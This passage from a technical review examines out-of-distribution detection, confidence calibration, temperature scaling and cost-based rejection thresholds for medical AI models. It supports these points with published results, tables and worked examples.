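A more accurate density model isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar data scores −2 and +2 as equally unusual, although almost everything near −2 is familiar. A wrong model that places the centre far below zero would separate the two groups better, but choosing it would require seeing the unfamiliar data first.

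### Results on medical images

Large differences are easy to detect. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a two-stage check that separated 50 brain MRI scans from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images with 99% accuracy. The test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which would have been harder to detect.

Gutbrod and colleagues ran a much tougher test, with 24 detectors, 14 datasets and three models. One model recognises dividing cells in tumour samples, another recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third is the Alzheimer's model. The table gives the AUROC on near-OOD inputs for six of the detectors. ViM combines the raw scores with a feature-based measure.

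| Detector | Cells | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57% | 40% | 49% | 49% |
| Maximum softmax | 56% | 50% | 54% | 53% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62% | 55% | 98% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63% | 76% | 96% | 79% |
| ViM | 63% | 81% | 98% | 81% |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 92% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

On average, the two detectors based on the model's output were about as good as guessing, because a model can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When the surgery model labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in the familiar videos and 94% in videos of robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which used different instruments. Output-based detectors do better on everyday photographs, so a developer who picks a detector from a general benchmark could easily pick a bad one for medicine.

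Gutbrod and colleagues qualify the impressive result in the last row. That detector uses the network's early layers, which respond to simple things like edges and colours, and many of the unfamiliar images came from other scanners or hospitals. Its performance fell sharply when the cells came from the same scanner and institution and only the cell type was new, so it seems to detect mainly changes in equipment. The team also tuned the settings of all 24 detectors on samples of the near-OOD data, an advantage a hospital would lack.

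Lotfi and colleagues tested their normalizing flow on a model that grades brain tumours from MRI. Its AUROC was 84.61%, against 80.87% for a Mahalanobis detector and 80.65% for ViM. The results varied enormously with the type of change:

| What was unfamiliar | Scans | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Organ (abdomen or lower spine) | 230 | 100% |
| Imaging method | 300 | 94% |
| Artificial damage, such as noise or blur from movement | 750 | 91% |
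| Population (children, or patients in sub-Saharan Africa) | 159 | 70% |
| Diagnosis (stroke, multiple sclerosis, past epilepsy surgery or a healthy brain) | 620 | 68% |

The headline figure is an average weighted by number of scans, so it depends on how many of each type the team included. More than a third of the unfamiliar scans were artificially damaged copies. For the 779 scans from a new population or with a new diagnosis, the same calculation gives about 70%.

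The detector built on a tumour-grading model had an AUROC of 59% for strokes and 63% for healthy brains. This is likely because, as Li and colleagues argue, a network learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of just 54%, because the network's training had not required it to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Similarly, a network can learn to grade tumours without learning much about what a healthy brain looks like.

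One remedy is to train the detector on examples of what it should reject. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, did this for a model that outlines lung tumours on CT. Their detector, RF-Deep, takes features from the regions the model has marked as tumour and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees. The forest learns from lung-cancer scans and unsuitable scans, and as few as 20 unsuitable scans were enough for good results. Google researchers had earlier used a similar idea for rare skin conditions.

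RF-Deep's AUROC was 95.8% for scans of patients with blood clots in the lung and 93.3% for chest scans of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. A Mahalanobis detector using the same network's features reached 87.3% and 84.5%. Both reached at least 99% on abdominal scans. The fairer test for a hospital uses a type of scan that the detector was not trained to reject. In that test, RF-Deep reached 91.2% and 91.0% on the two chest sets, still better than the Mahalanobis detector.

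These are good results for near-OOD scans, but they may overstate how well the method works. The cancer scans and the unsuitable scans came from different public collections, so the forest could have learned to recognise the collection as well as the disease. The method also works only when the model marks something as tumour, which it did on almost 90% of the unsuitable scans.

Vision-language models can also detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing an image with written descriptions of the familiar classes. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested seven such models in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* and tried adding detail about the organ, disease and lesion to the descriptions. The added detail helped most with changes in image quality or imaging method, but it did not help consistently, and some versions became worse at spotting ordinary photographs.

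### Results on hospital records

Detectors also catch obvious changes in patient records more reliably than subtle ones. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) used two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV, and models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. When the familiar patients came from one database and the unfamiliar ones from the other, the best detectors had AUROCs of 100% and 99.8%. Some of this success may reflect differences in record-keeping, since the inputs included how often staff had recorded each measurement.

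The team then split each database by patient characteristics. With patients over 70 as the familiar group, the best AUROC for detecting younger patients was 52% in eICU and 57% in MIMIC-IV. The best for a split by ethnicity in eICU was 61%. The best result on a subtle change was 80%, when the familiar patients had all started in a heart unit. The low scores are probably not all due to weak detectors, because no detector can separate a patient of 68 from one of 72 when their results are identical.

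The next result is harder to excuse. The team multiplied one value in familiar records by 10, 100 or 1,000. For the simplest type of network on eICU data, the AUROC of maximum softmax fell from 41% to 27% to 14% as the error grew, because the network became more confident as the records became more absurd. The mistyped lactate in the earlier example had the same effect. Distance-based detectors improved as the error grew, and the best reached about 92% for a thousandfold error. A simple range check would catch most errors of that size, so there is little point in relying on an OOD detector for them.

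### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 scans to a model and 100 of them are unsuitable. A detector flags 90% of the unsuitable scans and 10% of the suitable ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Suitable | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or 8%, are right, because suitable scans outnumber unsuitable ones by 99 to 1. AUROC doesn't depend on that ratio, so it can be high even when most flags are wrong. If this detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for suitable and unsuitable scans, its AUROC is about 96.5%, higher than most of the near-OOD results above. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.9%.

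Real detectors can do much worse on this measure. Lotfi and colleagues' flow flagged 68% of familiar scans at the cut-off that caught 95% of all unfamiliar ones. In the hospital above, it would raise about 6,800 flags, and 1.4% of them would be correct.

The hospital could instead set a looser cut-off that catches only far-OOD scans. The flow caught at least 95% of abdominal and spinal scans without flagging any of the 155 familiar scans. But 155 scans are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is zero. A true rate of 2% would produce no false alarms in a sample that size about 4% of the time. If the rate were 2% and 1% of the hospital's scans were of the wrong organ, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. Developers need to test on thousands of ordinary scans to predict what share of flags will be right.

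### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The main objection to OOD detection is that doctors want to know whether an answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only a rough guide to that. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that even a perfect OOD detector can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and reports that both happen on popular test sets.

In the same set of 10,000 scans, the model might be wrong on 30 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would reject all 100 unfamiliar scans, preventing 30 errors and discarding 70 correct answers. The other 495 errors would remain, so the error rate would fall only from 5.25% to 5%. If a confidence rule also rejected 100 scans, and the model was wrong on half of them, the rule would prevent 50 errors even if it ignored familiarity.

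In Gutbrod and colleagues' surgery test, the model often chose its "no instrument" class with high confidence for pictures of bowel polyps. That answer is probably correct even though the input is unfamiliar, but the benchmark counts the detector's failure to flag the picture as a miss. The opposite case, a wrong answer on a familiar input, is common and accounted for nearly all the errors of the commercial radiograph tool described earlier.

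Whether an input is unfamiliar is still related to whether the model gets it wrong. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that predictions were worse for out-of-distribution patients in two applications, comparing intensive-care units and predicting falls. The objection that unfamiliar inputs aren't necessarily misclassified is also much weaker for unseen diseases than for changed scanners, because a model can't give the right diagnosis if it isn't on the model's list.

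*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) seems right to argue that researchers should score a detector on the model's errors if its purpose is to catch them. The detector would still get credit for flagging a disease missing from the training data, but not for flagging images from a new scanner if the model reads them correctly.

Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took this approach with models that outline the liver. They called a scan out-of-distribution (OOD) if the model's outline was poor, with less than 95% overlap with an expert's outline on a standard measure (less than 80% for one model).

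The first attempt with the Mahalanobis distance failed. There were so many features that inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours and storing the result took 75.5 GB. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans and about 1.5 billion for test scans, whether the outline was good or poor, and the AUROC was 48%. Compressing the features to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, raised the AUROC to 93% and cut the calculation time to three seconds.

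The table gives the AUROC for each detector's best version:

| Test scans | Poor outlines | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 MRI | 14 | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 352 MRI, first model | 7 | 57% | 85% | 87% |
| 352 MRI, second model | 349 | 45% | 96% | 98% |
| 248 CT | 22 | 72% | 68% | 65% |

No detector was best on all four rows, and none did well on CT. Maximum softmax was the best of the three on two rows, although it was nearly useless in Gutbrod and colleagues' near-OOD tests. The figures are also less reliable than they look, because the team chose the best settings using the same scans that produced the results, and the two middle rows depend on only seven poor outlines in one case and three good ones in the other.

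Six of the 27 MRI scans illustrate the objection. They came from a patient with a large tumour who was missing parts of the liver. Both distance-based detectors correctly rated these scans as much more unusual than the rest, but the quality of the model's outlines on them varied widely.

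## What it means for a confidence score to be calibrated

Unlike an OOD detector, a confidence score is meant to estimate directly how likely an answer is to be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level *p*,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* is the correct answer and *P̂* is the model's confidence. If a model that predicts a single event is calibrated, 30% of the patients it puts at 30% risk should have the event. Each patient either has the event or doesn't, so calibration is a property of groups and can't be checked on one patient.

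### Expected calibration error

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into ranges and compare the average confidence in each range with the share of right answers. These are invented results for 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
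| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 430 | 86% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each range:

$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

In the table, this is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 9%.

ECE treats overconfidence, which lets errors past a threshold, the same as underconfidence, which only lowers coverage, so it is not an error rate. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) states that an ECE of 10% means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. But a model that always gives 90% confidence and is always right also has an ECE of 10%.

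### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE of 4–10%, and that modern networks tended to be overconfident. They argue that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. The extra confidence carries over to new cases, where the network is less accurate.

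Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, the temperature *T*. The developer collects cases with known answers that played no part in training, runs the finished model on them and records the raw scores *z*. Softmax then converts the scores as usual, except that the developer first divides each one by *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer keeps the value of *T* that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall, and the system uses it for every new patient. Suppose a two-class model assigned 95% confidence to its prediction in every collected case but was right in 80% of them. The best temperature would be about 2.1, which lowers the 95% to 80%.

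A temperature of 2 changes the shares for the cat photograph in the earlier example from 63%, 26% and 11% to 48%, 31% and 21%. The top answer is still pneumonia, because dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. Temperature scaling therefore does not change a classifier's answers or its accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that it is the only method with this property among those that recalibrate by taking weighted sums of the raw scores and adding constants.

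A more flexible method than temperature scaling can easily do worse. Matrix scaling gives each class its own weighted sum of all the raw scores, which means fitting more than 10,000 numbers for 100 classes. On one 100-class image model, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling, but matrix scaling raised it to 25.5%. Temperature scaling can also fail if it is fitted on too few cases. If the model gets them all right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence score to 100%. One remedy Mattei and Loureiro suggest is to keep the temperature at 1 or above.

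Confidence scores can also come from an ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If three networks give pneumonia 90%, 90% and 30%, the average is 70%, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, but Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gets much of the benefit by comparing versions of a single network saved at different stages of training. An ensemble's confidence still needs checking, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

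### A calibrated model can be useless

If 5% of a population is ill and a model gives every patient a 5% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated. It also can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, so its AUROC is 50%. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a model can have no calibration error by always predicting the average. Rejection can't improve such a model, because every patient has the same score and any threshold rejects either everyone or no one.

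A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving every ill patient a 2% risk of illness and every healthy patient 1%. It ranks patients perfectly, but among 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, it predicts only about 10 cases. This model is much easier to repair than the first, because its scores already separate ill patients from healthy ones, and recalibration can't add that information to a model that lacks it. In a two-class model, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the confidence scores, so a rule that rejects the least confident 10% of cases would reject the same patients before and after.

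Real models can also be well calibrated without being the most useful. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that models built on similar patients were usually both better calibrated and more useful. In one hospital's patients, however, models from two other groups were more useful for treatment decisions and gave a wider range of predicted risks.

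### A good average can hide a bad class

Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses, all with 90% confidence:

| Diagnosis | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 980 | 892 | 91% |
| Rare disease | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The ECE is zero, although the model is wrong on most of its rare diagnoses. If the developer calculated the gap for each disease separately, the weighted average would still be only 2%. A threshold of 80% would let through all 12 false diagnoses of the rare disease. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it can't lower the confidence for one disease and leave the other unchanged.

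Poor calibration can also cause a system to reject correct outputs. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested a model that assigns any of 50 diagnosis codes to a hospital record. Withholding the least certain 10% of individual code decisions improved the results, but withholding many more made them sharply worse. The team attributes this decline to uneven calibration across the codes, which meant that a single threshold rejected too many correct codes for some diagnoses.

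### Why calibration can fail at another hospital

Calibration depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, and it gives one patient there a 50% risk. That patient's findings have raised the odds of disease fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. At a second hospital, where the disease looks the same but only 5% of patients have it, the same findings raise the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a risk of about 17%, but the model still gives 50%.

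The second hospital might not notice the error, because every patient's odds are off by the same factor and the ranking is unchanged. Temperature scaling can't correct it. In a sigmoid model, 50% corresponds to a raw score of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so a 50% prediction stays at 50%. The hospital would need to subtract about 1.56 from every raw score.

Researchers report this kind of shift as a calibration intercept, which should be zero. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 71% in the development group and 72% in 100 patients elsewhere, but its intercept in the second group was −1.04. In that group, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 26%. The condition was less common in the second group, as in the example above.

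A model can also be miscalibrated at a new hospital for reasons other than prevalence. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital for a long time after repair of the aorta. Its calibration intercept was 0.005 at the home hospital and 1.63 at another, where a predicted risk of 50% meant a true risk of about 84%. The paper attributes the longer average stay at the second hospital to differences in care, referrals or discharge policies, and more data about the patient would not reveal a hospital's discharge policy.

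Models can be recalibrated at each hospital, but *Against reflexive recalibration* argues that nobody has settled how local recalibration should be. Patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. Recalibration also can't help if a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the AUROC of one widely used sepsis model ranged from 82% to 92% across four US health systems.

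Fisch and colleagues propose rejecting cases whose confidence score is unreliable. They train a second network on artificially altered data to recognise them. In tests that included predicting lung cancer from CT scans, this reduced calibration error among accepted cases by 18–25% compared with simpler rules. The method depends on the artificial changes resembling real ones, which a developer can't guarantee.

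Published calibration figures can be too good when the same data is used to choose a calibration method and to report its error. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models of antibiotic resistance from 7.5 million results at four US medical centres. They chose between calibration methods by comparing expected calibration error (ECE) on the test data, then reported the ECE from that same data. They accept that the models need independent calibration checks before clinical use.

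### How language models express confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence into three families, based on token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement between repeated answers. No family was reliably best. Some methods based on stated percentages did better on doctor–patient dialogues, but they were clearly weaker than the other two families on cases from medical licensing exams. The models in the studies below are older than the best available in late 2026.

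**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can be the confidence score. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 70–87%, compared with 51–70% for the confidence the models stated.

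The probabilities ranked the answers well but bunched near the top of the scale. For GPT-4o, the best cut-off rounded to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66%, so even an answer with a very high probability could be doubtful.

The result also depends on which tokens the researcher counts. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) averaged over the whole written answer of a small model and got an AUROC of 40%, worse than guessing. This may be because most words in an explanation reflect phrasing, not the choice of diagnosis. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) adds that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences, and some companies don't make them available.

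Any model can state its confidence as a percentage when asked, and newer models' percentages are better calibrated. Boie and colleagues gave six models 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for GPT-4o. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration, as Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Averaged across models, the ECE ranged from 4.1% for questions about skin to 14.1% for social and preventive medicine.

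These numbers can be much worse on unusual questions. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured an ECE of 4.0% for GPT-5 on 500 ordinary questions. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose the new option only 19.2% of the time, and its ECE rose to 60%. The test is somewhat unfair because the questions still contained all the clinical information, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate replacement.

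GPT-4o chose the new option more often, 38.2% of the time, but its confidence was less useful for rejection. It gave wrong answers with more than 80% confidence on 42.8% of the questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5. An 80% threshold would therefore have rejected most of GPT-5's wrong answers but less than a third of GPT-4o's. The same threshold would probably have rejected many of GPT-5's right answers to the ordinary questions, where its average confidence was 81%.

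**Agreement between repeated answers.** The third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues asked a relatively small model (8 billion parameters) each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 US licensing questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. No threshold on agreement can catch these errors because their scores are already at the maximum.

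The team then retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14–27% of cases where the original answer was wrong and 3–6% of cases where it was right. A change is therefore a useful warning, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers may be more informative when the case itself is difficult. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested models on four decisions that doctors also disagree about, and found that individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time when given the same request five times.

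### Why rejection needs a true probability

A confidence score that ranks cases well is enough to decide which ones to reject first. To decide where to stop rejecting, a hospital has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the drawbacks of rejecting a case, and a threshold set this way is correct only if the score is a true probability.

Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting the case and passing it to a doctor. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 10%, so the threshold is 90% confidence. In the first table above, 500 answers pass this threshold, with an average confidence of 96%. If that figure were accurate, 20 of them would be wrong, which is as bad as 200 rejections, so answering would be better than rejecting all 500. But 70 are wrong, which is as bad as 700 rejections, so the hospital would have done better to reject them all.

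## When to reject: costs, thresholds and coverage

The 90% threshold in the last example is one case of a general rule that Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived. Let an error cost 1, a rejection cost *d* and a right answer nothing. If the most likely class has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − *p* is more than *d*, so the system should reject when

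$$\max_i p_i < 1 - d$$

In the last example, *d* was 0.1, which gives the 90% threshold. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so rejection is pointless if it costs at least half as much as an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which *d* varies from case to case, which would suit a hospital where a second opinion costs more at night.

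Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. If raising the threshold from 90% to 91% makes the system reject another 100 cases, its answers to 9 or 10 of them would have been wrong. A developer can add up the expected errors this way without knowing any correct answers.

Both results assume that the probabilities are exact. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when they aren't. If a model overstates the probability of pneumonia and understates that of fluid, a single threshold accepts too many diagnoses of pneumonia and rejects too many of fluid. They propose a separate threshold for each class. On remote-sensing images of farmland, this gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test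 data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose a missed illness costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a referral to a specialist 2. If a patient's risk of illness is *p*, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 100*p*, and answering "ill" has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*).

| Risk of illness | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "ill" | Cost of referral | Cheapest |
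|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | "Healthy" |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 2 | Referral |
| 30% | 30 | 3.5 | 2 | Referral |
| 80% | 80 | 1 | 2 | "Ill" |

Suppose a missed illness costs 100, a false alarm costs 5 and a referral costs 2, and let *p* be the patient's risk of being ill. "Healthy" has a lower expected cost than a referral when 100*p* is less than 2, so when the risk is below 2%. "Ill" has a lower expected cost than a referral when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 2, so when the risk is above 60%. The system should refer patients whose risk is between 2% and 60%. If it couldn't refer, it should switch from "healthy" to "ill" at a risk of about 4.8%, where either answer has an expected cost of about 4.8. If a referral cost more than that, it would never be worthwhile.

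A single confidence threshold can't reproduce this rule. At a risk of 10%, the model is 90% confident in "healthy" but should refer the patient. At a risk of 65%, it is only 65% confident in "ill" but should answer.

The rule depends on accurate risk estimates. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 1% when their true risk is 5%. The system answers "healthy" for all of them, at an expected cost of 1,000, but 50 are ill, so the actual cost is 5,000. Referring them all would have cost 2,000, and calling them all ill would have cost 4,750.

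The same four-point error would be harmless if the model predicted 30% and the true probability was 34%, because the system would refer the patient either way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold a probability falls. Calibration therefore matters most near the thresholds. When misses are very costly, the lower threshold is close to zero, and an error large enough to change the decision there may hardly affect the average calibration error.

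### Deferring to a particular doctor

The flat cost of 2 assumes that the specialist is always right. If the specialist misses 10% of ill patients, a referral costs 2 + 10*p*. The lower threshold then rises only from 2% to 2.2%, but the upper one falls from 60% to 20%. The right rule therefore depends on the accuracy of whoever receives the case, and a confidence score contains no information about that.

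Learned deferral uses past cases to estimate when a model should defer to a clinician. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, does this for medical images without changing the diagnostic model. It uses the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn which ranges of the score to trust and which to pass to a clinician. The learned rule fits the clinicians in those records, so it could be wrong for a hospital with less experienced ones. Learning the rule also requires cases that both the model and a clinician have read, which many hospitals won't have.

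*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts rejection methods by how they connect to the model. A separate filter, such as a plausibility gate, works with any model but can't learn from the model's mistakes. A dependent method, such as a confidence threshold or CoDoC, uses a score from the model's output and is only as good as that score. An integrated method trains the model and the rejection rule together, which can work better but requires a new model.

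### Choosing a threshold from past results

Costs like those above are often hard to agree on. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start instead from an error rate that the user will accept, and then answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. The trade-off is visible in a risk–coverage curve, which plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. The 1,000 invented answers from the earlier calibration example give three points on such a curve:

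| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 250 | 25% |
| 70% | 80% | 160 | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 70 | 14% |

If a model is wrong on 25% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, its selective risk (the error rate among the cases it answers) stays at 25% at every level of coverage. If every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one, selective risk would fall to zero once coverage was reduced to 75%. Rabanser attributes the gap between a real curve and this ideal to five sources: inherently uncertain cases, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small samples, and a remainder not explained by the other four.

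A developer could choose a threshold by finding the lowest one that meets the target on held-out cases. But some thresholds will meet it by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore calculate an upper bound *b* on the true error rate. If the system accepts *m* held-out cases and gets *k* of them wrong, *b* is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

Here *δ* is the acceptable chance that the true error rate is higher than the bound. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)<sup>*m*</sup> = *δ*. No errors in 100 accepted cases shows, with 95% certainty, only that the error rate is below 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 accepted cases without an error.

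The method ranks the held-out cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the method lowers the threshold to accept more cases; otherwise, it raises the threshold. This search takes 13 steps for 5,000 cases. The method divides *δ* by 13 because each step is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday pictures, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% certainty. On about 5,000 new pictures, the system classified 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

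For this method, the score only has to rank cases and doesn't need to be a true probability. A poor ranking mostly reduces coverage, but if it is bad enough, there may be no threshold that meets the target. *Learn then Test* (2021), a later paper, applies the same binomial calculation within a broader framework for controlling error rates and demonstrates it on a much larger set of everyday pictures.

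The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it may fail at another hospital. It also covers only the average error rate among accepted cases, which can be low even if the system misses most patients with a rare disease.

### A test on intensive-care patients

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, examined rejection for 25 conditions at once, including kidney failure, stroke and shock. The data came from intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital and included 7,841 training cases. One model used only measurements from the patient's record, one used only a chest X-ray, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two. The team trained each model with five random seeds.

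They rejected predictions in order of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the stated risk is 50%. They then calculated the AUROC among the remaining predictions at many thresholds and summarised the results as a "selective AUROC". If rejection removes the predictions that the model ranks badly, this should be higher than the ordinary AUROC. On average it was lower for all five models:

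| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 68.1% | 62.5% | 1.4% |
| X-ray only | 65.4% | 64.3% | 9.4% |
| MeTra | 70.7% | 66.1% | 2.3% |
| DrFuse | 72.6% | 67.7% | 2.5% |
| MedFuse | 73.9% | 70.5% | 2.1% |

MedFuse had the best AUROC and a low calibration error, so standard measures did not reveal its problems with selective prediction. The largest drop from ordinary to selective AUROC was for acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke), from 85.6% to 56.0%. Rarity seems to explain much of the difference between conditions. Selective AUROC was higher than ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients in the training data, but lower for 15 of the other 16.

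Lechuga López and colleagues blame calibration that differs between patients with and without a condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was 49.2% among patients who had the condition and 8.9% among those who didn't. In all three combined models, conditions with higher calibration error among affected patients also tended to have lower selective AUROC.

This explanation is doubtful, because splitting patients by their true diagnosis makes even a perfectly calibrated model look bad. Consider an invented model for stroke:

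| Stated risk | Patients | Patients with a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 3.3% | 900 | 30 |

Both stated risks are correct, but for the 80 patients who had a stroke, they are on average 68 points below the actual outcome (100%). The entropy rule first rejects the 100 patients with a stated risk of 50%. The other 900 all have the same score, so the AUROC falls from 79% to 50%. The error rate also falls, from 8% to 3.3%. A lower selective AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated or that rejection has made its answers less accurate.

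The study gives good reason to doubt that rejection makes a model safe for rare conditions. In the invented example, the system answers "no stroke" with 97% confidence for 30 patients who have had one, so rejecting uncertain cases would not catch them. A rule based on costs could help. With the costs used earlier, the threshold for referral is a 2% risk, so the system would refer all 900 patients at 3.3%. But it would also refer the 100 patients at 50%, and so would answer no cases.

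The attempted fixes also suggest that poor calibration is only part of the problem. Temperature scaling left MedFuse's selective AUROC at 70.5%. Giving more weight to patients with rare conditions during training raised it to 76.4%, even though the overall calibration error more than doubled, to 4.9%. The team describes the gains from this reweighting as small and rarely significant, which may be true of individual conditions but understates MedFuse's average gain. The team used only past data from one hospital and cautions against generalising to other tasks.

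### Rejecting unreliable probabilities

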